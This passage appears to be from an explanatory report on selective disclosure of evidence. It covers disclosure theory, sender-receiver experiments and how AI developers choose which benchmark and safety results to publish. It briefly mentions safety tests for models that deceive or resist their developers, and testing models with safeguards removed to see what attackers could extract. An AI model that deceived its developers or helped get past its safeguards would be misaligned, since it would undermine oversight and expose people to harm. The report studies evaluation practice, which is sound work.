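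Evidence from medical devices suggests that firms may react less to losing secrecy about their own products than these models imply. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some types of device and released 6 million adverse event reports that it had withheld. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, find that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mostly because firms reacted to information about their competitors' products rather than to losing the ability to withhold information about their own. They measured innovation rather than safety testing, so firms may still have cut back on tests.

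### Staying ignorant on purpose

A sender can also influence the receiver by choosing a test that leaves the truth partly unknown. Suppose 30% of products are good, and a regulator approves a product if it is at least 50% likely to be good. A test that revealed quality exactly would get 30% of products approved. The seller instead picks a test that every good product and three in seven bad products pass. Half of the products that pass are good, so the regulator approves all of them, which is 60% of all products.

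The seller in this example hides nothing. After a failure it knows the product is bad, and after a pass it has approval and no reason to find out more. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) shows that such full disclosure is typical when a sender can learn in private at no cost and can prove at least some news that is better than what the receiver already believes. In equilibrium, the receiver learns everything the sender discovered, so the sender can influence the receiver only by choosing not to learn some things.

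In Escudé's model, the best rules for the receiver make only one claim verifiable, that the product is certainly good. This reverses the usual advice to make as much evidence verifiable as possible. Under these rules, the seller above could win approval only by running the test that reveals quality exactly. Real tests rarely prove safety with certainty, so a regulator could only approximate these rules, by refusing to give credit for passing weak tests.

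### When one more test is tempting

The seller had no reason to test again after a pass because the regulator could only approve or reject. Intermediate rewards can provide a reason. Lou describes a professor who wants a raise and whose research has a 20% chance of being good. The dean gives a small raise, worth 1 to the professor, if that chance reaches 40%, and a big one, worth 1.2, if it reaches 80%.

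If the dean could see every experiment, the professor would choose one that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. The research would pass half the time, and when it did, its chance of being good would rise to 40% and the professor would get a small raise.

When the experiments are private, this plan fails. After a pass, the professor can secretly run a second experiment that settles whether the research is good. If it is, the professor shows both results and gets the big raise; if not, the professor shows only the first pass and hopes for the small one. The dean expects this and discounts a single pass. The professor does best by running a stricter experiment, which bad research passes only one time in sixteen. A pass then brings the big raise at once, so the professor has no reason to continue. But research passes this experiment only 25% of the time,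 so the professor's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

To show any experiment, Lou's professor must also show all the earlier ones, but can leave out later ones. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Shaofei Jiang, 2019) studies the opposite case, in which the sender can drop only the beginning of a record. Hedge funds often trade with their own money before accepting outside investors, who don't know when trading began. A manager whose weekly returns were low, low, high, high, high can say that trading began in the third week.

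Some managers in Jiang's equilibrium show early low returns that they could have cut. If every manager with mostly low returns showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that a manager with only slightly more low returns than high ones would do better to show them all. Managers with poor records therefore differ in what they report, and investors rate these reports no lower than an empty record. If two ways of cutting a record give the same surplus of high returns over low ones, the manager shows at least the longer one, because managers with short records cannot copy it.

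Dai and colleagues model a sender who commits to one public experiment and may run others in private, and they show more generally when follow-up tests hurt the sender. One condition is that the first experiment sometimes leaves the receiver with a belief at which the sender could gain by proving the truth. The professor's example meets this condition, because at a belief of 40% the professor could still get a bigger raise by proving that the research is good. In the seller's example, the receiver already approves the product at a belief of 50%, so the seller has nothing to gain from further proof.

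The receiver must also be unsure enough about how many private tests the sender can run. If the receiver knows that the sender can run exactly three more, the sender can run three meaningless tests and publish them all, which proves that it has no hidden results. If the number is uncertain, a sender who can run one more test than another can copy the other's behavior and use the extra test only when it might help. If the original plan still worked, each additional test would therefore raise the sender's payoff. Payoffs have an upper limit, so they cannot keep rising over a long range of possible numbers of tests, and the plan must fail.

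If the receiver is almost sure of the number of private tests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender does nearly as well as if it could commit to running none. But if the receiver thinks any number is possible, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver assumes the worst about anything the sender leaves open, so the sender chooses a first experiment that reveals the whole truth.

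## Experiments on how people send and read selected evidence

In these models, receivers know how senders behave and adjust for it correctly. Economists test this assumption, the last of the five premises behind unraveling, by paying people, usually students, to play sender and receiver. In these experiments, receivers often become more skeptical when they should, but not by enough.

### Reading silence

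Jin and colleagues had 324 people play 45 rounds of a game with a single piece of evidence. The sender saw a secret number, equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5, and either showed it or stayed silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. By the unraveling argument, senders should show every number above 1. They showed more than 90% of their 4s and 5s, but only 45% of their 2s and 11% of their 1s.

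Hiding a 2 was profitable because receivers who got no feedback between rounds guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average when the sender stayed silent. They underestimated how often senders disclosed the middling numbers. Receivers in one group thought senders had shown 28% of their 2s, when the true figure was 43%, so they overestimated how often a silent sender had a 2.

Receivers' habit of overestimating undisclosed numbers was hard to correct. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for one last decision, receivers' losses stayed about as large. Many people who hid low numbers skillfully as senders still made this mistake as receivers. Seeing the true number after every round did help, and receivers in that group had almost stopped overestimating by the last 15 rounds. Seeing a summary of how often senders had shown each number did not improve participants' guesses.

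Jin and colleagues conclude that buyers may learn to interpret a company's silence about whether its cereal is crunchy, because they find out when they eat it, but not a restaurant's silence about whether its kitchen is clean. A regulator reading a developer's test report is more like the restaurant's customer, because it may never find out what the missing results were.

### An experiment with urns

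To compare concealment with selection, Farina and colleagues recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. In each round, a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew N balls from it, each marked A, B, C or D. The red urn had the same mix of letters as the good product in the earlier letter-grade example, and the yellow urn had the same mix as the bad one. The sender saw the color of the urn and all N balls, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver, who knew N and K, stated the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more if the stated probability was higher, and the receiver had a better chance of winning a prize if it was more accurate.

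Each student played 30 rounds of one of six versions of the game, always in the same role. In these versions, K was 1 or 3, and N was equal to K, 10 or 50. After each round, both players saw the color of the urn and every ball the sender had held. Farina and colleagues analyzed the last 15 rounds, after the players had had a chance to learn.

When N equaled K, senders could leave balls out but had no extras to choose from. They filled 66% of the space when K was 1 and 63% when K was 3. In theory, leaving out a D makes no difference, but these senders also left out better balls. When N was 10 or 50, senders filled between 95% and 100% of the space because they nearly always had something good to show.

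Senders also showed better balls as N grew. If an A counts as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2, and a D or an empty space as 1, balls picked at random would average 2.5. When reports had room for three balls, the average report scored 2.27 when N was 3, 3.24 when it was 10, and 3.54 when it was 50. Of all senders, 56% showed their best balls in at least 80% of the rounds.

The next table shows how informative these reports were. The predictions differ slightly from those given earlier because they use the balls the computer actually drew. The third column shows what a perfect reader could have learned from the senders' reports, and the last column shows what receivers learned.

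| Version | Predicted | Available to a perfect reader | Learned by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, N = 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| K = 1, N = 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| K = 1, N = 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| K = 3, N = 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| K = 3, N = 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| K = 3, N = 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

When senders had room to show three balls, what receivers learned fell from 0.59 to 0.15 as N rose from 3 to 50, as the theory predicts for a large pool. With room for one, it fell from 0.31 to 0.23, a drop small enough to be chance. The reports became more informative as N rose from 3 to 10, going from 0.73 to 0.82, as predicted for a moderately large pool, but receivers gained almost nothing from this. Room for three balls instead of one helped receivers a great deal when N was 10 but not at all when N was 50.

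### Senders who would not mislead

When senders could show only one ball out of fifty, their reports should have been nearly worthless, at 0.06, but a perfect reader could have reached 0.38. To find out why, Farina and colleagues grouped senders by how far their reports fell short of the best they could have made, separately for rounds with red urns and rounds with yellow urns.

Most senders behaved much as the theory predicts, but every version had a minority whom Farina and colleagues call *deception averse*. With K at 3, they were 9% of senders when N was 10 and 17% when N was 50. They showed their best balls when the urn was red, but when it was yellow they held good balls back and often showed their worst. No sender could lie, since every ball was real, but these senders seemed unwilling to create a false impression even with true evidence.

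A few such senders make a large difference when the pool is large. Suppose that every sender has an A among fifty balls and can show only one ball. If they all show the A, the report contains no information. Now let a share d of senders refuse to show an A from a yellow urn. Any other ball then proves that the urn is yellow, and an A raises the chance that it is red to 1/(2 − d). The informativeness of the reports works out at

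√(d / (2 − d))

which is 0.33 if one sender in five refuses. That is most of the way from zero to the 0.38 that Farina and colleagues measured.

Refusing to mislead cost senders fairly little in this experiment. With K at 3 and N at 10, deception-averse senders earned 32 points a round, compared with 60 for those who followed the theory. The difference was worth about 34 cents, and about 17 cents when N was 50. A company with a product launch at stake has a much stronger incentive to mislead. If deception-averse senders are rarer among companies than among students, selected reports from large pools will be closer to the theory's 0.06 than to 0.38.

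Deception aversion may also explain a puzzle in earlier research. Senders who are free to lie usually reveal more than the theory predicts, but senders who can only show or withhold evidence seem to reveal less. Farina and colleagues point out that most disclosure experiments, like that of Jin and colleagues, use games in which the theory predicts full disclosure. Senders in those games cannot reveal more than predicted, so any departure from the theory must be toward revealing less.

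### Reading selected results

Receivers understood that a good report is weaker evidence when it comes from a larger pool. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 0.82 on average when N was 1, exactly what one randomly drawn A implies, and at 0.64 when N was 50. For N = 50, the theory predicts 0.50, and accounting for deception-averse senders raises the correct answer only slightly.

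Farina and colleagues also compared reports of similar quality across versions of the game to see how much receivers lowered their guesses when N rose above K. Receivers made about two-thirds of the correct adjustment in three of the four comparisons and about four-fifths in the fourth.

The next table shows how far guesses exceeded the best possible guess, in percentage points.

| Space | N = K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
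|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 6.6 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| K = 3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 12.1 |

When N equaled K, most of the error came from reports that left out balls. Receivers who saw nothing guessed too high by 10 points when K was 1 and by 15 when K was 3. Those who saw a full report guessed 5 points too high when K was 1, and their average error was indistinguishable from zero when K was 3. Full reports picked from a larger pool produced errors of 5 to 12 points. Farina and colleagues conclude that receivers misread concealed and selected evidence about equally badly, but that selection does more harm overall because it is much more common. Receivers saw reports with concealed balls in about a third of rounds when N equaled K, while nearly every report from a larger pool was selected.

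Treating selected evidence as a fair sample is called *selection neglect*. Farina and colleagues show that a mixture of two kinds of receiver could produce the whole pattern of errors. Some would reason correctly, while others would take the balls they see at face value and conclude nothing from the ones they don't. If a third of receivers were of the second kind, the average adjustment would be two-thirds of the correct one. The same averages would arise if every receiver adjusted two-thirds of the way, so the averages alone are not enough to tell which description is right.

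Feedback corrected receivers' guesses less here than in the secret-number game. Receivers saw the urn's color and all of the sender's balls after every round, but their guesses were still too high in the last 15 rounds. A likely reason is that the evidence was noisy. In the secret-number game, a receiver who guesses 3 for a silent sender and then sees a 1 knows at once that the guess was too high. Here, a receiver who answers 0.64 after seeing an A would need many rounds to notice that the urn is red only a little over half the time.

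### A simulated duty to disclose

A rule requiring senders to fill all K spaces would change very little when N is larger than K, because senders fill the space anyway and the harm comes from how they choose what to show. Farina and colleagues therefore simulated the rule's effect in the simplest version of the game, where the sender has one ball and room to show it.

In this version, the simulated senders behaved like the students: 55% acted roughly as the theory predicts, 18% were deception averse and 27% were in between. The simulated receivers' guesses had the same average and spread as the real ones. Informativeness was 0.32 with voluntary disclosure. It stayed at 0.32 when every sender had to show the ball and receivers responded to each ball as before. It rose to 0.34 if receivers' guesses also became correct on average because they no longer had to think about the sender's motives.

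The rule stopped some senders from hiding bad balls, but the gain was small because it also stopped deception-averse senders from hiding good balls that came from a yellow urn. Hiding those balls had given readers useful information. A perfect reader would have done slightly worse under the rule, with informativeness falling from 0.46 to 0.44 when K and N were 1, and from 0.73 to 0.69 when they were 3. The rule would help more if senders were less reluctant to mislead.

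### When an omission is easy to see

A receiver might become more suspicious when a sender discloses one fact and leaves out another. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) tested this with 120 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Half played a version of the secret-number game without feedback. The other half played one in which the sender had two independent numbers and could show both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each number separately. In theory, a sender who shows only one number must be hiding a 1.

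Senders with two numbers disclosed more bad news than senders with one, showing 33% of their 1s and 2s compared with 17%. They showed just one of their two numbers in more than a third of rounds, and in about half of those rounds the number they hid was higher than 1.

Receivers overestimated the hidden numbers. Their average guess was 2.25 in the one-number game, where the true average was 1.79, and 2.58 in the two-number game, where it was between 1.83 and 1.91. A partial report did not make them more suspicious. They guessed about the same whether the sender had hidden one number or both, and they often thought the hidden number might be higher than the one they could see.

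Farina and Leccese asked senders and receivers what they believed. Senders expected receivers to guess 1.97 for each number if they hid both, but only 1.75 for the hidden number if they showed the other. They therefore disclosed bad numbers to avoid a suspicion that receivers did not feel, and earned less as a result. Nobody received feedback, so senders could not discover this. In a market where they could watch buyers react, they might learn to hide the bad numbers again.

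### Selected samples and random ones

Di Tillio and colleagues showed that a receiver can do better with selected evidence than with random evidence. Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested a simple case. A project has two sites, each equally likely to be worth 50 points or nothing. A researcher tests one site, and an evaluator sees the result without knowing which site it came from. The evaluator either approves the project and receives its full value, or rejects it and keeps a sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher always wants approval.

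In the first half of the experiment, researchers chose a site blindly. In the second half, they learned the value of one site before choosing. A researcher who wants approval should then test that site if it is good and the other site if it is not. Researchers did this 84% of the time.

Either result implies a lower project value if the site was selected than if it was random. After a bad result from a random site, the other site still has an even chance of being good, so the project is worth 25 points on average. After a bad result from a selected site, both sites must be bad, and the project is worth nothing. A good result implies an average value of 75 if the site was random and 67 if it was selected. An evaluator who can keep 10 points by rejecting the project should therefore approve it after a bad result only if the site was random. If the evaluator can keep 70, the same applies after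 a good result.

The next table shows how often evaluators approved in these two cases. Some faced a human researcher, and others faced a computer that always selected in the second half.

| Case | Researcher | Approval, random site | Approval, selected site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad result, 10 points to keep | Human | 60% | 43% |
| Bad result, 10 points to keep | Computer | 88% | 37% |
| Good result, 70 points to keep | Human | 51% | 46% |
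| Good result, 70 points to keep | Computer | 65% | 46% |

Evaluators moved in the right direction in every row, but the changes were statistically reliable only with the computer. Part of the difference may be because evaluators doubted that a human researcher would select evidence. Each group had only 18 evaluators, so the evidence is thin. Every group also played the random half first, so practice may explain some of the changes.

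Selection still helped evaluators when they had 10 or 40 points to keep. With 40, they should approve any project with at least one good site, and a researcher who looks for a good site is more likely to find it. With 70, selection left them slightly worse off. The evaluators' results match the theory for a fully rational evaluator, but the researchers' results do not. With 70 points, such an evaluator would reject every selected result, so selection should have lowered the researchers' approval rate. Instead, it rose from 29% to 34%, because evaluators discounted good results too little. In the published version, *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (2023), Degan and colleagues again report that evaluators allow too little for selection but may still gain from it.

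### Experts and unknown pools

Nearly all of these receivers were students. The best evidence on professional readers comes from *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009). Fund companies mostly advertise their better-performing funds. Koehler and Mercer showed such advertisements to novice investors and financial professionals, and both groups treated the figures as representative unless the advertisement made the selection obvious.

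In a further experiment with advertising by a large, well-known company, a simple cue about the wider set of funds corrected the mistake, although readers' skill in statistical reasoning also mattered. Koehler and Mercer argue that people understand selection but do not think about the pool behind the figures. If so, professional experience will not protect readers unless something prompts them to ask how many results there were. A regulator who spends weeks on a report and can question the company may do better than someone quickly reading an advertisement, but none of these experiments gave receivers that much time or let them question the sender.

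Farina and colleagues also made the receiver's task easier by telling receivers the value of N, so that any mistakes would come from misreading selection and not from wrong guesses about the size of the pool. Readers of real reports usually have to guess it. Farina and Leccese cite two experiments, by King and Wallin and by Dickhaut and colleagues, that tested uncertainty about what the sender holds in the setting of Dye's one-result model. The results of both broadly fit the theory.

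The students in the urn experiment knew that there were fifty balls and still made only about two-thirds of the correct adjustment for selection. A reader who cannot tell whether a developer picked its six results from six or from fifty has much less information. A reader who never thinks about the pool would make no adjustment. In the urn game with one ball to show, that reader would see an A picked from fifty and put the chance of a red urn at 82%, when the true chance is little better than even.

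## What AI developers test and what they publish

An AI developer writes for several receivers. Customers and investors want to know what a new model can do. Regulators and outside researchers also want to know what harm it could do, and rival developers read the same pages to see how far behind they are. Most published results appear in a release announcement, which presents the model's strengths, or in a *system card* or model report, which describes the developer's safety tests.

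Some of this evidence is easier to fake than the rest. Once a model is on sale, anyone can rerun a public benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule), so an invented score would probably be discovered. Outsiders can't rerun a test whose questions are secret, or one that the developer ran on a version it never released. A developer could add another score to a web page with little effort, but few readers would look at a hundred of them.

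For AI developers, the weakest of the five premises is that the receiver knows what the sender holds. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that benchmarks are cheap and quick enough for developers to run regularly while building a model. A developer that runs 40 benchmarks on ten successive versions, each with three different prompts, holds 1,200 results. Readers of a system card usually don't know how many tests the developer ran or how many versions, prompts and settings it tried.

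### What release announcements include

Developers may run many tests, publish only some of the results, and choose those results because they are favorable. Critics often treat these as one claim, but each needs different evidence. An account of how developers work is enough to show that they run many tests. To show that they publish only some of the results, a critic must know of results they left out. To show that they choose the favorable ones, a critic must see the missing results or have other evidence of how the developer chose.

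*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63% were used by only one developer, and 39% appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it that way.

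This is good evidence that each announcement reports only a selection of benchmarks, and that customers can't easily compare one model with another. It is weaker evidence that developers selected the favorable results, because a model built for coding and one built for images call for different benchmarks, and new benchmarks appeared throughout the year. Anyone with access to the released models could run the omitted benchmarks and see whether the scores were worse than the announced ones, but Baack and colleagues did not. They also left out system cards, where most safety results appear.

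A missing score doesn't prove that a developer is hiding a result. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gathers published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and more than three-quarters of the table, about 8,600 cells, is empty. For any empty cell, a developer may be hiding a score, or nobody may have run the test. Readers, like the investors in Dye's model, can't tell which.

An omission is easier to notice when a developer drops a test that it used to report. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which of the 56 benchmarks it examines appear in recent releases. OpenAI reported one measure of social bias for GPT-5 in August 2025, accuracy on a benchmark called BBQ, and Anthropic reported the same one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. The entries for OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 include no bias benchmark from the list. OpenAI may simply have lost interest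 in BBQ, but a reader who compares the releases can at least ask about the omission.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The clearest case of a large pool of unpublished results comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public leaderboard for chatbots. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time.

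For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies owned the anonymous models. They found 27 private variants from Meta, all tested in March, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. The public leaderboard showed a score only for a model that its developer released, so readers could not see the other variants' scores or how many had been tested.

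Suppose all 27 variants were equally good. Their scores would still differ by luck, because each depends on a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of 27 scores is on average

∫ x · 27 · φ(x) · Φ(x)^26 dx ≈ 2.0

standard errors above the true value, where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. For a model that plays n battles against well-measured opponents of equal strength, the standard error is about 347/√n points. The next table converts the bias into points.

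| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the real leaderboard twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

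*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, objects that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. They did, and chance would produce a gap of about 17 points, but a company that picks the best of several scores benefits from such chance differences. LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena answers that these figures depend on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

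The two sides partly measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator's technical note on the simulation, distinguishes picking a lucky variant from picking a better one. If 27 variants differ in quality and Meta releases the best, users get a better model and its high score is deserved. Only the part of the score due to luck is misleading, and it shrinks as visitors cast new votes on the released model. If the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants starts 13 points too high after 3,000 votes and then receives 2,000 new ones, the excess falls to about 8 points when all the votes count equally.

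New votes can't correct the score if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. Meta's entry on the leaderboard was an experimental version of Llama 4 customized to please human voters. Willison (2025), who blogs about AI, quotes the leaderboard's operator as saying that Meta should have made this clearer. The operator then added the standard version to the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues showed that companies held many results, of which the public saw only one, and that picking the highest would have given a company an advantage. They never saw the private variants' final scores, so they could not show that Meta or any other company released its highest-scoring variant. They acknowledge that most of them worked at or with Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They say that only a few favored companies knew about private testing. LMArena replies that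 its policy has been public since March 2024, that any company may test privately, and that Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw a variant before testing is complete. If a company tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Readers can therefore rely on the final score to choose a chatbot, but not to judge how good Meta is at building them. The other 26 scores would help with that, but, as Willison complains, they remain unpublished.

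### Gaps in safety reports

For safety results, readers depend mostly on the developer's own report, and reports differ widely in what they cover. There is no equivalent of the steady supply of new votes that Arena gets from outsiders.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the tests for dangerous capabilities that eight developers had reported by late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described tests in all four areas covered: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and models that deceive or resist their developers. xAI described tests in three areas, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba described none. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 4 could help people plan chemical or biological attacks, but gave no details of the tests.

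These silences justify different conclusions. Readers know that Meta has results, so they have reason to suspect that the details are unflattering or the tests were weak. DeepSeek may never have run such tests, which is worrying in another way but is little evidence of what the results would have been.

One entry in the comparison shows how a developer can report an omission well. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks, and published results for five. It said it left out the other two because they required internet access, which raised security concerns. Readers therefore know how many results are missing and can judge whether the stated reason is plausible.

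Developers publish less about their tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or programming with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a project led by Leon Staufer, examined 30 widely used agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* summarizes the results. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and 23 agents had no published results from outside testers. Only four agents had their own system cards. Of the 13 most independent agents, four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

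Staufer says that developers disclose much more about what their agents can do than about safety. This pattern would appear if developers left out unfavorable results, but also if they had never run the tests. Some developers rely on the safety report for the underlying model, but Staufer objects that such a report does not cover the risks created by an agent's tools and memory. These developers may have no results about those risks to withhold.

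### Missing details about published tests

Outsiders need details about a test to interpret its published score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks the chemical and biological tests in spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist of such details. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

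At least one report fully or partly met each of 16 of the comparison's 23 criteria, but none met any of the other seven. No report included an example question, a full account of how the testers had prompted the model, or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The best practices were also spread across different reports. The Gemini report fully or partly met only five of the 19 applicable criteria for its best-documented test.

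OpenAI gave o3 and its older model o1 a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, asking for one correct answer to each question, and both scored 59%. When the test's creators asked for every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have missed o3's improvement over o1. The creators published their recommended format only after the report came out, so the example doesn't show that OpenAI chose the easier format to hide anything.

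Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models on six tests but gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, the same results looked much less reassuring. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

These three reports were among the most detailed at the time, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has improved over the years. Their method also cannot detect whether a developer left tests out, because STREAM scores how well a report describes the tests it includes. A developer could run twenty tests, publish the six with the most favorable results, and still score well by describing those six thoroughly.

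Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the reports would not justify their conclusions even if every score were accurate. OpenAI, for example, reported that o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biological tests, but concluded that the model could not yet give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon. It did not explain how the scores supported this conclusion. The conclusion could still have been right, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. But a developer that doesn't say in advance which scores would be alarming can describe almost any scores as reassuring.

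### Choosing the settings

A developer can also report every test and still select favorable results by choosing how to run each one. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes the many choices behind a single score, such as the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use and how the tester runs the model. Five choices with two options each make 32 versions of one test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's finding that testers rarely disclose many of the choices that matter.

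Developers also choose how many attempts a model gets at each task. A model that solves a task on 10% of its attempts scores 10% if it gets one try. If it gets ten independent tries and needs only one success, it scores 65%. A developer would report the higher figure to advertise the model's skill and the lower one to show that the model is safe. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72.

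Weak testing has a similar effect. Meta concluded from some of its tests that a model had no dangerous hacking skills. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that the model was not dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its evidence did not support it. In another case, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for a version of Claude on a set of research tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had obtained 0.51 on the same tasks. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable.

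Stein-Perlman says these examples are cherry-picked because public information does not allow a systematic review. They show how large the errors can be, but not how common they are. They also do not show intent, since poor testing may come from haste. But mistakes that favor the developer will tend to go uncorrected, because a developer has less reason to fix a test that produces a low danger score than one that makes its product look stupid.

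Developers also choose whether to test a model before or after adding safeguards. A test before safeguards measures what the model could do if someone removed or bypassed them, and a test afterward measures whether the safeguards work. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that most developers reported results from only one of these tests. Anthropic reported on versions of Claude 3.5 that rarely refused requests, and Google reported only on the finished version of Gemini 1.5. OpenAI reported both kinds of results for o1.

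To show why a model's knowledge and its refusals both matter, Bowen and colleagues asked four models harmless chemistry questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make. GPT-4o and o1 each answered between 70% and 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o and o1 would look equally risky in a report that covered only knowledge. If the report covered only refusals, readers would not learn how much more an attacker could get out of o1 than out of Gemini by defeating its safeguards.

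Developers have since replaced the models described in these findings, and their practices have changed. By late 2025, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included versions trained to help with any request, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Unfavorable results that developers published

Developers publish some unfavorable results, so they do not follow Shin's strategy of disclosing every success and no failure. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it was treating GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which calls for stronger safeguards, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks.

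In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). The company restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws.

Developers could be this candid partly because they expect outsiders to discover bad results anyway. Suppose a bad result does a developer 10 units of harm if it discloses the result itself, 30 if someone else exposes it later, and none if it stays secret. The developer does better to disclose if the chance of exposure is above one in three. If developers reason this way, we should see them publish mainly the bad results that outsiders could find themselves. The GPT-5 result fits this explanation, because an outside group, SecureBio, also tested the model's biological skills. The result for Claude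 Mythos Preview fits less well, because most outsiders could not test a model that Anthropic had not released.

A developer may also publish unfavorable results because its researchers want to warn colleagues elsewhere, or because it values a reputation for honesty more than one good headline. But as with Dziuda's advisers, a few admissions do not prove that the rest of the report is complete. A reader can tell from the GPT-5 announcement that OpenAI sometimes publishes results that make its models look dangerous, but not how many such results it has withheld.

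### Good reasons to withhold

A developer may also have legitimate reasons to withhold details of its tests. Publishing the questions from a bioweapons test can spread dangerous information, and a model later trained on those questions may score well without having the skill being tested. A full description of how testers got a model to perform at its best could help attackers do the same, or help competitors.

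Reed and colleagues accept these concerns and suggest ways around them. A developer can redact a pathogen's name in an example question. It can also show the full details to an independent reviewer who then vouches for them publicly, which earns credit under STREAM. OpenAI had already published a partly redacted question in an earlier study, so redaction is practical in at least some cases.

Security concerns can justify a developer withholding much of a test's contents, but rarely the number of tests it ran. A statement such as "we ran twenty biological tests and describe six here" gives an attacker almost no useful information, and it gives readers the number they most need to interpret the six.

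### When a warning also informs a rival

A low score on a test of a dangerous capability is usually the favorable result, but a high score also shows that the developer has built something powerful. Ding notes that OpenAI's chief executive later called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing".

Ding models a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a hazard and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, which also benefits the laboratory because it would suffer in an industry-wide accident. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress. The rival may then speed up its own research. This hurts an advanced laboratory more, because it has a valuable lead to lose.

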